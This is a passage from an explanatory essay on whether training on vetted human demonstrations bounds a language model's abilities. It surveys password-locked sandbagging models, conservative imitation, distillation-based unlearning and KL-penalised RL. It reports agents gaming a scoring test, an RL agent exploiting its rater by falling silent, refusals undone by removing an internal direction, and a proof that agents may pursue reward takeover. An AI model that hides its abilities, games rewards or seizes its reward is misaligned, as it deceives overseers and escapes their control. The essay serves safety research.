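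Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method transferred to mathematics with a PGR of 0.94 and to coding with a PGR of 0.47. The second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried to game the test. The researchers disqualified the tricks they found, but 0.97 is probably still somewhat too high because the agents had unlimited attempts.

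One of the methods, with a PGR of 0.78, gets the extra skill from the base model's own judgment. Before any tuning, it prompts the base model to choose the better of two chat responses. It uses these choices and other clues to estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong, and in those cases uses the base model's judgment instead. This is the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4. They attribute its failure to the way they prompted the base model for its preferences, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

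Demonstrations can matter as much as pretraining, though. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used RL to train versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in three settings with weak feedback. The only version that generalized well in all three had first gone through extra pretraining on relevant material, then SFT on answers with the reasoning written out. Extra pretraining followed by SFT on final answers alone failed, and SFT on written reasoning without the extra pretraining helped only somewhat. The demonstrations apparently taught the model how to use what it had learned in pretraining.

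### Learning from a stronger teacher

If demonstrators set the level of skill, a model should become more able when it imitates someone better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their main dataset held roughly 87,000 examples on many subjects, taken from conversations shared online and other public collections.

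Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on broad data | Tuned on similar questions |
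|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the last column, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers much like those in the test. Training on these closed 36 percent of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64 percent for the larger, calculated the same way as PGR. Some of these changes probably reflect format, because the test accepts only short, exact answers, which the models learned to give from the targeted data but not from the broad conversations.

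Style transferred much more easily than knowledge. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model did so 13 percent of the time, and the imitator with the most training did so 81 percent of the time. ChatGPT used a list again in 83 percent of second answers to the same questions. The imitators also produced less toxic text as they trained on more data, partly because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. So a model can acquire a demonstrator's restraint without its ability, at least on ordinary prompts.

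Copying a demonstrator's good conduct can lead a model that knows less to behave badly. For example, a model trained to imitate ChatGPT explained a machine learning method in the same orderly, confident way as ChatGPT, but got it completely wrong. An honest expert writes confidently because she knows the answer, but a model without her knowledge may learn only the confidence. Gudibande and colleagues warn that demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge train it to guess. Vetting the expert would not catch this problem, because all her answers were true.

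These models were small by today's standards and were fine-tuned on at most 150 million tokens. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy keeps rising with more examples of a task, so the experiment doesn't rule out that stronger teachers can pass on skill. Olmo 3's developers rely on stronger teachers to do this. Gudibande and colleagues concluded from their experiment that a better base model helped far more than additional imitation data.

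### Imitating a weak performer on purpose

A student that surpasses its weak teacher has kept at least some of its skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether skill survives when a model does copy a weak performer. The researchers trained models to give strong answers when a prompt contained a certain password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor programs of a 1-billion-parameter model, so anyone who tested it without the password would have thought it a poor programmer.

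The researchers then tuned these models further without using the password:

- On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, one good demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to restore most of the hidden skill.
- On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, this took a few hundred examples.
- Demonstrations in one subject also restored skill in others, even when each subject had its own password.
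- Demonstrations from a mediocre model made the locked model better than the mediocre model, but often left it far below its full ability.

RL could also restore the skill without good demonstrations, as long as the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. RL recovered most of the coding skill but worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model rarely solved a problem while imitating the weak model, which left RL with few correct answers to reward.

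Imitating a weak performer had therefore hidden the skill without removing it. The design made this outcome more likely than it would be with ordinary weak demonstrations, because the same training also rewarded strong answers whenever the password appeared, which kept the skill in use. Jain and colleagues' networks had no such password, and their old abilities still came back quickly, but the networks were tiny.

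Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small networks on a toy task with the lock in place from the start, to check whether the skill had returned so easily only because they had added the lock after pretraining. These networks needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still a small number.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) restores hidden skill by altering a model's activations, and reports that this works as well as fine-tuning across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method also worked on three coding models that had learned to give a weaker model's answers. On models that other researchers had locked, it recovered 94 and 99 percent of the gap for two versions of Mistral, but only 44 percent for a Gemma model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may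 be easier to unlock than models that hide their skill because of goals that emerged in training.

### Can a safety case rely on human-level ability?

The experiments suggest that the base model largely determines how much skill can be easily elicited, and the demonstrations affect how much of that skill the tuned model shows by default. Demonstrators can also add skill, but mainly on the tasks they demonstrate and with a lot of data. A developer therefore can't argue that an assistant lacks a skill just because none of its demonstrators had it.

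A model that is more skilled than the contractors in the pool can do more harm than they would, even if it misbehaves no more often. Suppose the contractors would write the letter to the grandmother once in 1,000 requests, and their letters would fool one woman in five. A model that writes it equally often but fools three in five does three times as much harm, so it would have to write the letter a third as often to be as safe as the pool.

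The developer could instead propose a higher ceiling and argue that the assistant can't do what no human can. Cohen and Hutter's reply about takeover stories depends on this version of the argument, since those stories come from pretraining rather than from the contractors. But "human-level" could mean the level of a typical author, of the best specialist in each field, or of a large team of specialists working for years. A model that combines many specialists' knowledge could exceed the first two while staying within the "max human" level, which is high enough for some very dangerous projects. RL can also take a model past what it would learn from imitation, because it rewards results whether or not any human could have produced them.

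The remaining option is to measure the model's skill directly. Ordinary prompts can badly underestimate it, as they did for the locked models, so a careful developer would also fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out its full ability. This works best with expert demonstrations. If the model is more skilled than everyone in the pool, nobody there can write demonstrations at its level, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may then be unreliable. In their experiments, models fine-tuned on only mediocre demonstrations often stayed far below their full ability. The resulting score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's skill, while a safety case that relies on inability requires an upper bound.

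## What kind of training would make the demonstrators a bound?

To make the demonstrators a bound, a developer could train only on their work, add the intended persona to the pretraining data, copy the tuned model's behavior into a fresh network, or penalize the model during RL for departing from what the demonstrators would do. Researchers have analyzed or tested all four methods.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

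The most complete guarantee covers a learner that trains only on its demonstrator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe a "conservative" imitator. It starts with a large collection of models of how the demonstrator might behave, each with a prior weight, and does the following at every step:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose herself.
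2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The developer sets α in advance to some small number.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. If the kept models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

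In the earlier example of two careful speakers, the one who writes the letter to the grandmother when someone asks for it as a play still had about 9 percent of the weight after twenty ordinary demonstrations, so a model that averaged over the speakers sometimes wrote it. With α at 0.01, the conservative imitator keeps both speakers. One gives the letter a probability of 0 and the other gives a refusal a probability of 0, so the imitator does neither and asks the demonstrator. Once she has declined, the speaker who writes the letter drops out, and the imitator can decline such requests by itself.

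As long as the kept models include an exact model of the demonstrator, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed her own. If θ is the probability that the imitator asks her, it follows that

`P_imitator(action) ≤ (1 + θ) · P_demonstrator(action)`

where the left side includes the times when she chooses. An action she would never take never happens, and any other action is at most twice as likely as it would be if she were acting alone. Over a long task these factors multiply, so the guarantee depends on questions becoming rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that they do, in the sense that the expected sum of θ³ over infinite time is finite. They also prove that the exact model ever drops out with a probability of at most α/w, where w is its prior weight.

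They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, giving it about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked her about 487 times on average, or roughly 4 percent of the times a client needed a restaurant. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes, and none left in any of the 20 runs.

The proven limit on rare events is far weaker than this suggests. Suppose the imitator chooses between two actions at each of 1,000 steps, with w at 0.1 and α at 0.001. The formula's limit on an event's probability is then below 100 percent only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing it is below about 10^−346,000. The limit is zero for something she would never do, but no one can tell from her record whether she would never do it or would do it one time in a million. Cohen and colleagues don't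 know whether a better formula exists.

The proof also has three assumptions:

- One of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic.
- The developer has set α well below that model's prior weight, which they have to estimate without knowing which model it is.
- Neither the demonstrator nor anyone else reacts differently to an action depending on whether she or the imitator chose it.

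The demonstrator also has to stay on call indefinitely. For a popular assistant, a contractor might have to answer unusual requests at any hour while the user waits.

### Could a vetted pool write enough?

A developer who trained a language model only on text from vetted demonstrators would have far too little of it. If each of 40 contractors wrote 5,000 tokens a day for 250 days a year, together they would produce 50 million tokens a year. At that rate, they would need nearly 120,000 years to match the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. A model trained on only a few years of their writing would almost certainly be far less useful than any current assistant.

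In principle, the conservative imitator could still benefit from web text. Its proof requires only that the exact model of the demonstrator have some prior weight, so a developer could use the web to judge which kinds of demonstrator are plausible and then update only on the pool. But this procedure uses a weighted list of candidate demonstrators, which a trained network does not provide, and nobody has shown how to run it on a large language model.

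Even unlimited demonstrations might not capture how people improve over time. The LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that people's brains change as they master a new subject over months, whereas an imitator with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of that learning using only its temporary activations. As a thought experiment, the author imagines removing all linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. The author predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because each sentence would be gibberish to it every time it computed a new token.

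A commenter replied that a model can write explanations to itself, so that later steps build on earlier ones, and that RL could teach it to write useful ones. The author answered that such notes are only more textbook material, that the network has a limited number of layers in which to make sense of them, and that nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. Both expected the models of early 2026 to fail the test, which nobody has run, but they disagreed about whether larger models would too.

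For Cohen and colleagues, the imitator also has to model how a demonstrator learns, since her behavior can depend on everything that has happened to her. This makes an exact model of her even harder to obtain. A developer could instead add a separate process that updates the weights from the model's own experience. That might restore the ability to learn, but the imitation argument would not cover what the model learned that way.

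### Putting the intended persona into pretraining

If developers can't avoid pretraining on other people's text, they can still add text of their own. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution (a list of values and rules) and had a Qwen model comment on web documents in the voice of someone who holds those values. Each comment is a short first-person reflection that appears at a random point in the document, after a special marker, and responds only to the text before that point.

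They used a classifier to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5 percent of their 500 billion tokens, and added reflections to all of these and to an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections came to about 2.7 billion tokens, or about one in 185, compared with one in 6,000 for SmolLM3's demonstrations. The 40 contractors above would need 54 years to write that many. After pretraining, the team tuned the models on 300,000 conversations that the Qwen model had written in the same persona.

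They compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, only in its last stage, or not at all. One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. In another test, the models had to identify which of four choices complied with the constitution. The table shows how many percentage points better the models did when the reflections were included throughout pretraining.

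| Comparison | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than with late reflections | 4 | 19 |
| Fewer risky choices than with no reflections | 2 | 18 |
| More correct answers on hard constitution questions than with late reflections | 7 | 14 |

The early start mattered more in the larger model. That model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models with late or no reflections favored learning and creativity. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards. The team compared the probabilities the models gave to the listed options because the models often hedged or refused when they answered freely. The scores therefore show which answer a model favored, but it might behave differently while carrying out a task.

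They call the step that connects the assistant to the persona from pretraining *persona binding*. It worked only if the tuning conversations were in that persona. When they tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers, the extra benefit on the moral dilemmas largely disappeared. In another test, they removed every tuning conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles 21 percent as often as it did after full tuning, whereas the model without reflections never cited them. A value can therefore reach the assistant from pretraining even if no demonstrator expresses it. This helps the developer here, but a bad value would reach the assistant in the same way.

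Refusals were easier to undo. Reflections in the last stage of pretraining were enough to make models more resistant to attempts to bypass their rules, but this resistance collapsed in every model when the team disabled the internal direction associated with refusing. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2 percent. The lead on values shrank under these interventions but did not disappear.

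Minder and colleagues trained the model on the harmful documents as well as the reflections, and did not try to remove other authors from it. When they stopped the smaller model from learning to predict the harmful documents, its score on the constitution questions fell nearly to that of a model trained without reflections. The method therefore adds a strong, clearly marked character to the many others, and the network can presumably still write a swindler's letter. They have not yet tested whether the connection between the assistant and its persona survives RL.

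### Copying the tuned model into a fresh network

Another approach is to replace the pretrained network after tuning with a new one trained by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". If the teacher is a tuned assistant, it can supply outputs for trillions of tokens, which solves the pool's shortage of text. However, the student may also pick up abilities that the teacher has but no longer shows.

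Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with networks of 100 million parameters. They trained one network on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual network and one with random initial weights, to imitate the English-only network on both English and Korean text. Both students came to match this teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers then trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the other, which learned it about as slowly as the teacher did.

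This is the cleanest evidence that accurate imitation does not bound which behaviors can be recovered. Even on Korean text, the bilingual network matched its teacher far more closely than any developer is likely to match human demonstrators, yet it kept much of what it needed to predict Korean. An arithmetic experiment gave the same result with a teacher that had never learned multiplication or division.

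Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee and colleagues also made a teacher by suppressing the ability in a trained network. One method trains the network to assign equal probability to every token when given Korean text, while preserving its English. The suppressed network relearned Korean quickly, but a fresh student trained on its outputs learned it much more slowly. Some students were nearly as slow as a network that had never been trained on Korean.

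How limited the student is depends on how well the developer suppressed the ability in the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, one method left the teacher with 80 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent on the unwanted operations, multiplication and division. Another method left the teacher with 62 and 6.8 percent, and that teacher's student relearned multiplication and division more easily.

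The main drawback is the cost of training a network from scratch a second time. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed network instead of discarding it, then repaired it by distillation:

`starting weights = (1 − m) · suppressed weights + m · s · noise`

Here m is the share of the old weights to replace, and s is the strength of the random noise. A larger m made the ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the network's other abilities. At the strongest settings, the network resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. Perfect filtering requires labeling all the pretraining data, while this method needed labels for only 0.01 percent of it.

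The results were weaker on a more realistic problem. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a public Google model. Distillation made the knowledge harder to restore, but the model's score on a general knowledge exam fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects it trained the student on too little text, equal to only 0.015 percent of the original pretraining data.

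All of these experiments removed an ability that the researchers had chosen in advance and could separate from the rest. English text teaches a student almost no Korean. The ability to write the letter to the grandmother is harder to remove, because it draws on the same skills as writing an honest letter. A fresh student could learn these skills from the teacher's good answers and might need only a few examples to misuse them.

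The text used for distillation also matters. If a developer distills an ordinary assistant on web pages, some of those pages may contain swindlers' letters. The assistant can probably still predict how those letters continue, so the student would learn to predict them too. Distillation also copies small probabilities along with large ones, so there is no reason to expect a rare forbidden response to disappear unless the developer has first suppressed it in the teacher.

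### Penalizing departures during RL

The methods so far produce an imitator or something like one, but most developers go on to train their models with RL. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why RL on reward alone would abandon imitation altogether. The ideal result would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or share it among several that tie. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, π₀:

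`J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)`

The policy that maximizes this is the one given earlier for preference training, `π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)`. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence about which responses are wanted. On this reading, RL with a penalty reweights the starting model's possible responses. Suppose π₀ produces the letter to the grandmother one time in a million, and the letter's reward is 10β higher than that of any other response. The ideal policy then produces it about 2 percent of the time.

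Korbak and colleagues also describe a stricter target, which keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for acceptable responses and gives all others zero probability. A model that matched this target would never write the letter, but the developer would need a reliable test for unacceptable responses, and a network with a softmax output can only approximate the target.

### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

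A penalty for leaving π₀ protects against bad behavior only if π₀ is good. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues point out that imitation training makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small and the penalty on an RL agent keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but KL(agent‖demonstrator) can still be large. Suppose the demonstrator never writes the letter, while the imitator and the agent both write it one time in 200. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is then 0.005 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

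Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible program as a model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick a simple event, E, that has never happened so far. For every program that models the demonstrator, there is an altered version that behaves identically until E happens and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
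2. The altered version is longer by only Δ bits, which is what it takes to describe E, the reward and a search for high-reward actions. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Since E has never happened, both versions have predicted all the data equally well, and the demonstrations have done nothing to separate them.
4. When E happens, an RL agent can act like the altered versions from then on. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

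If Δ is 20, the altered versions have about a millionth of the weight, and the agent can follow them for the rest of its life with a total divergence of about 14 nats. This is the careless speaker problem again, except that the agent now has an incentive to imitate that speaker. If near-maximal reward requires something terrible, such as taking control of the reward, a penalty that permits that much divergence won't prevent it.

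More demonstrations help surprisingly little. Their number doesn't appear in the limit directly, and matters only because fewer simple events remain that haven't yet occurred as demonstrations accumulate. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

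They also show that a limit on total variation distance, the δ in the original safety argument, would be worse. Even if the imitator were perfect, an agent under such a limit would raise the probability only of actions that maximize reward. If the limit were 1 percent, the agent could add that full 1 percent to the probability of the act the developer most wanted to prevent.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open base model. The RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward was another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student sounded. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

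With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rating model scored an empty reply at a neutral 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because Mixtral also predicted more silence once the conversation had gone quiet. The agent even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it kept the conversation silent less consistently.

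GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred Mixtral's own conversations 89 percent of the time over those of the 20-nat agent and 85 percent of the time over those of the 10-nat agent. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent strayed further from real teachers than from the model of them, as the theory would suggest.

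The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behavior to which Mixtral still gave some probability, and RL amplified it. But the theorem relies on behavior being simple because it maximizes reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. A rude teacher is also very different from an AI that seizes control of its reward. The experiment still gives developers a reason to watch the total divergence over a conversation as well as the average per token, since one high-divergence change in behavior early on can alter everything that follows.

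### A more pessimistic reference

Cohen and colleagues propose to penalize departures from the conservative imitator instead. It gives every action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives. If an exact model of the demonstrator is among them, this is never higher than her own probability, and so

`KL(agent‖conservative imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator)`

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the conservative imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If she would never write the letter, the agent can't write it either, because any chance of doing so would make the divergence infinite. They describe this as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

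A budget in nats gives a strong guarantee against acts the demonstrator would never commit, but still only a weak one against acts she commits very rarely. If she would write the letter one time in a million, an agent that could use 10 nats on that one choice could write it about 76 percent of the time. With 1 nat, it could write it about 9 percent of the time.

The agent also has to ask for help when the plausible models disagree, because every action available to it may then carry too high a penalty. It would probably lose some skill too, because a rule against doing anything a person might not do also excludes some brilliant ideas. Cohen and colleagues still expect "decently-superhuman performance".

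The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the conservative imitator at a useful scale. An obvious approximation is to train several networks on the same demonstrations and use the lowest probability that any of them gives each action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility. Networks pretrained on the same web text might well miss the same ones.

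### Does RL take a model beyond its base?

Formulas that describe RL as reweighting a starting model don't determine how far the reweighting goes in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained by RL on math, coding and image-reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. It measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

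The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes a model much better at problem A, but the model stops finding the answer to problem B.

| Model | Solves A on one attempt | Solves B on one attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
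| After RL | 95% | practically 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The study also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the RL-trained models used. It concludes that the base model bounds what this kind of RL can teach. Distillation from another model, by contrast, could add ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

There are good reasons not to treat this as a general limit on RL. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. For a language model, whether RL adds something new depends on what counts as within the base model's range. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the accuracy on each step to 95 percent, the model completes it 36 percent of the time.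 Every step was within the base model's range, but nobody would have seen the complete solution in ordinary use.

The amount of RL also matters, because a limit that held for short training runs might not hold for much longer ones. The study dates from April 2025, and Minder and colleagues report that laboratories now run RL with compute comparable to pretraining.

Even if the base model did bound the final model's behavior, that bound would not support the safety argument, because the base model's range includes what it learned from swindlers and from people who write villains. The demonstrators' influence on the final model depends on the reward and on how much performance the developer is willing to give up to keep the model close to the demonstrated behavior.
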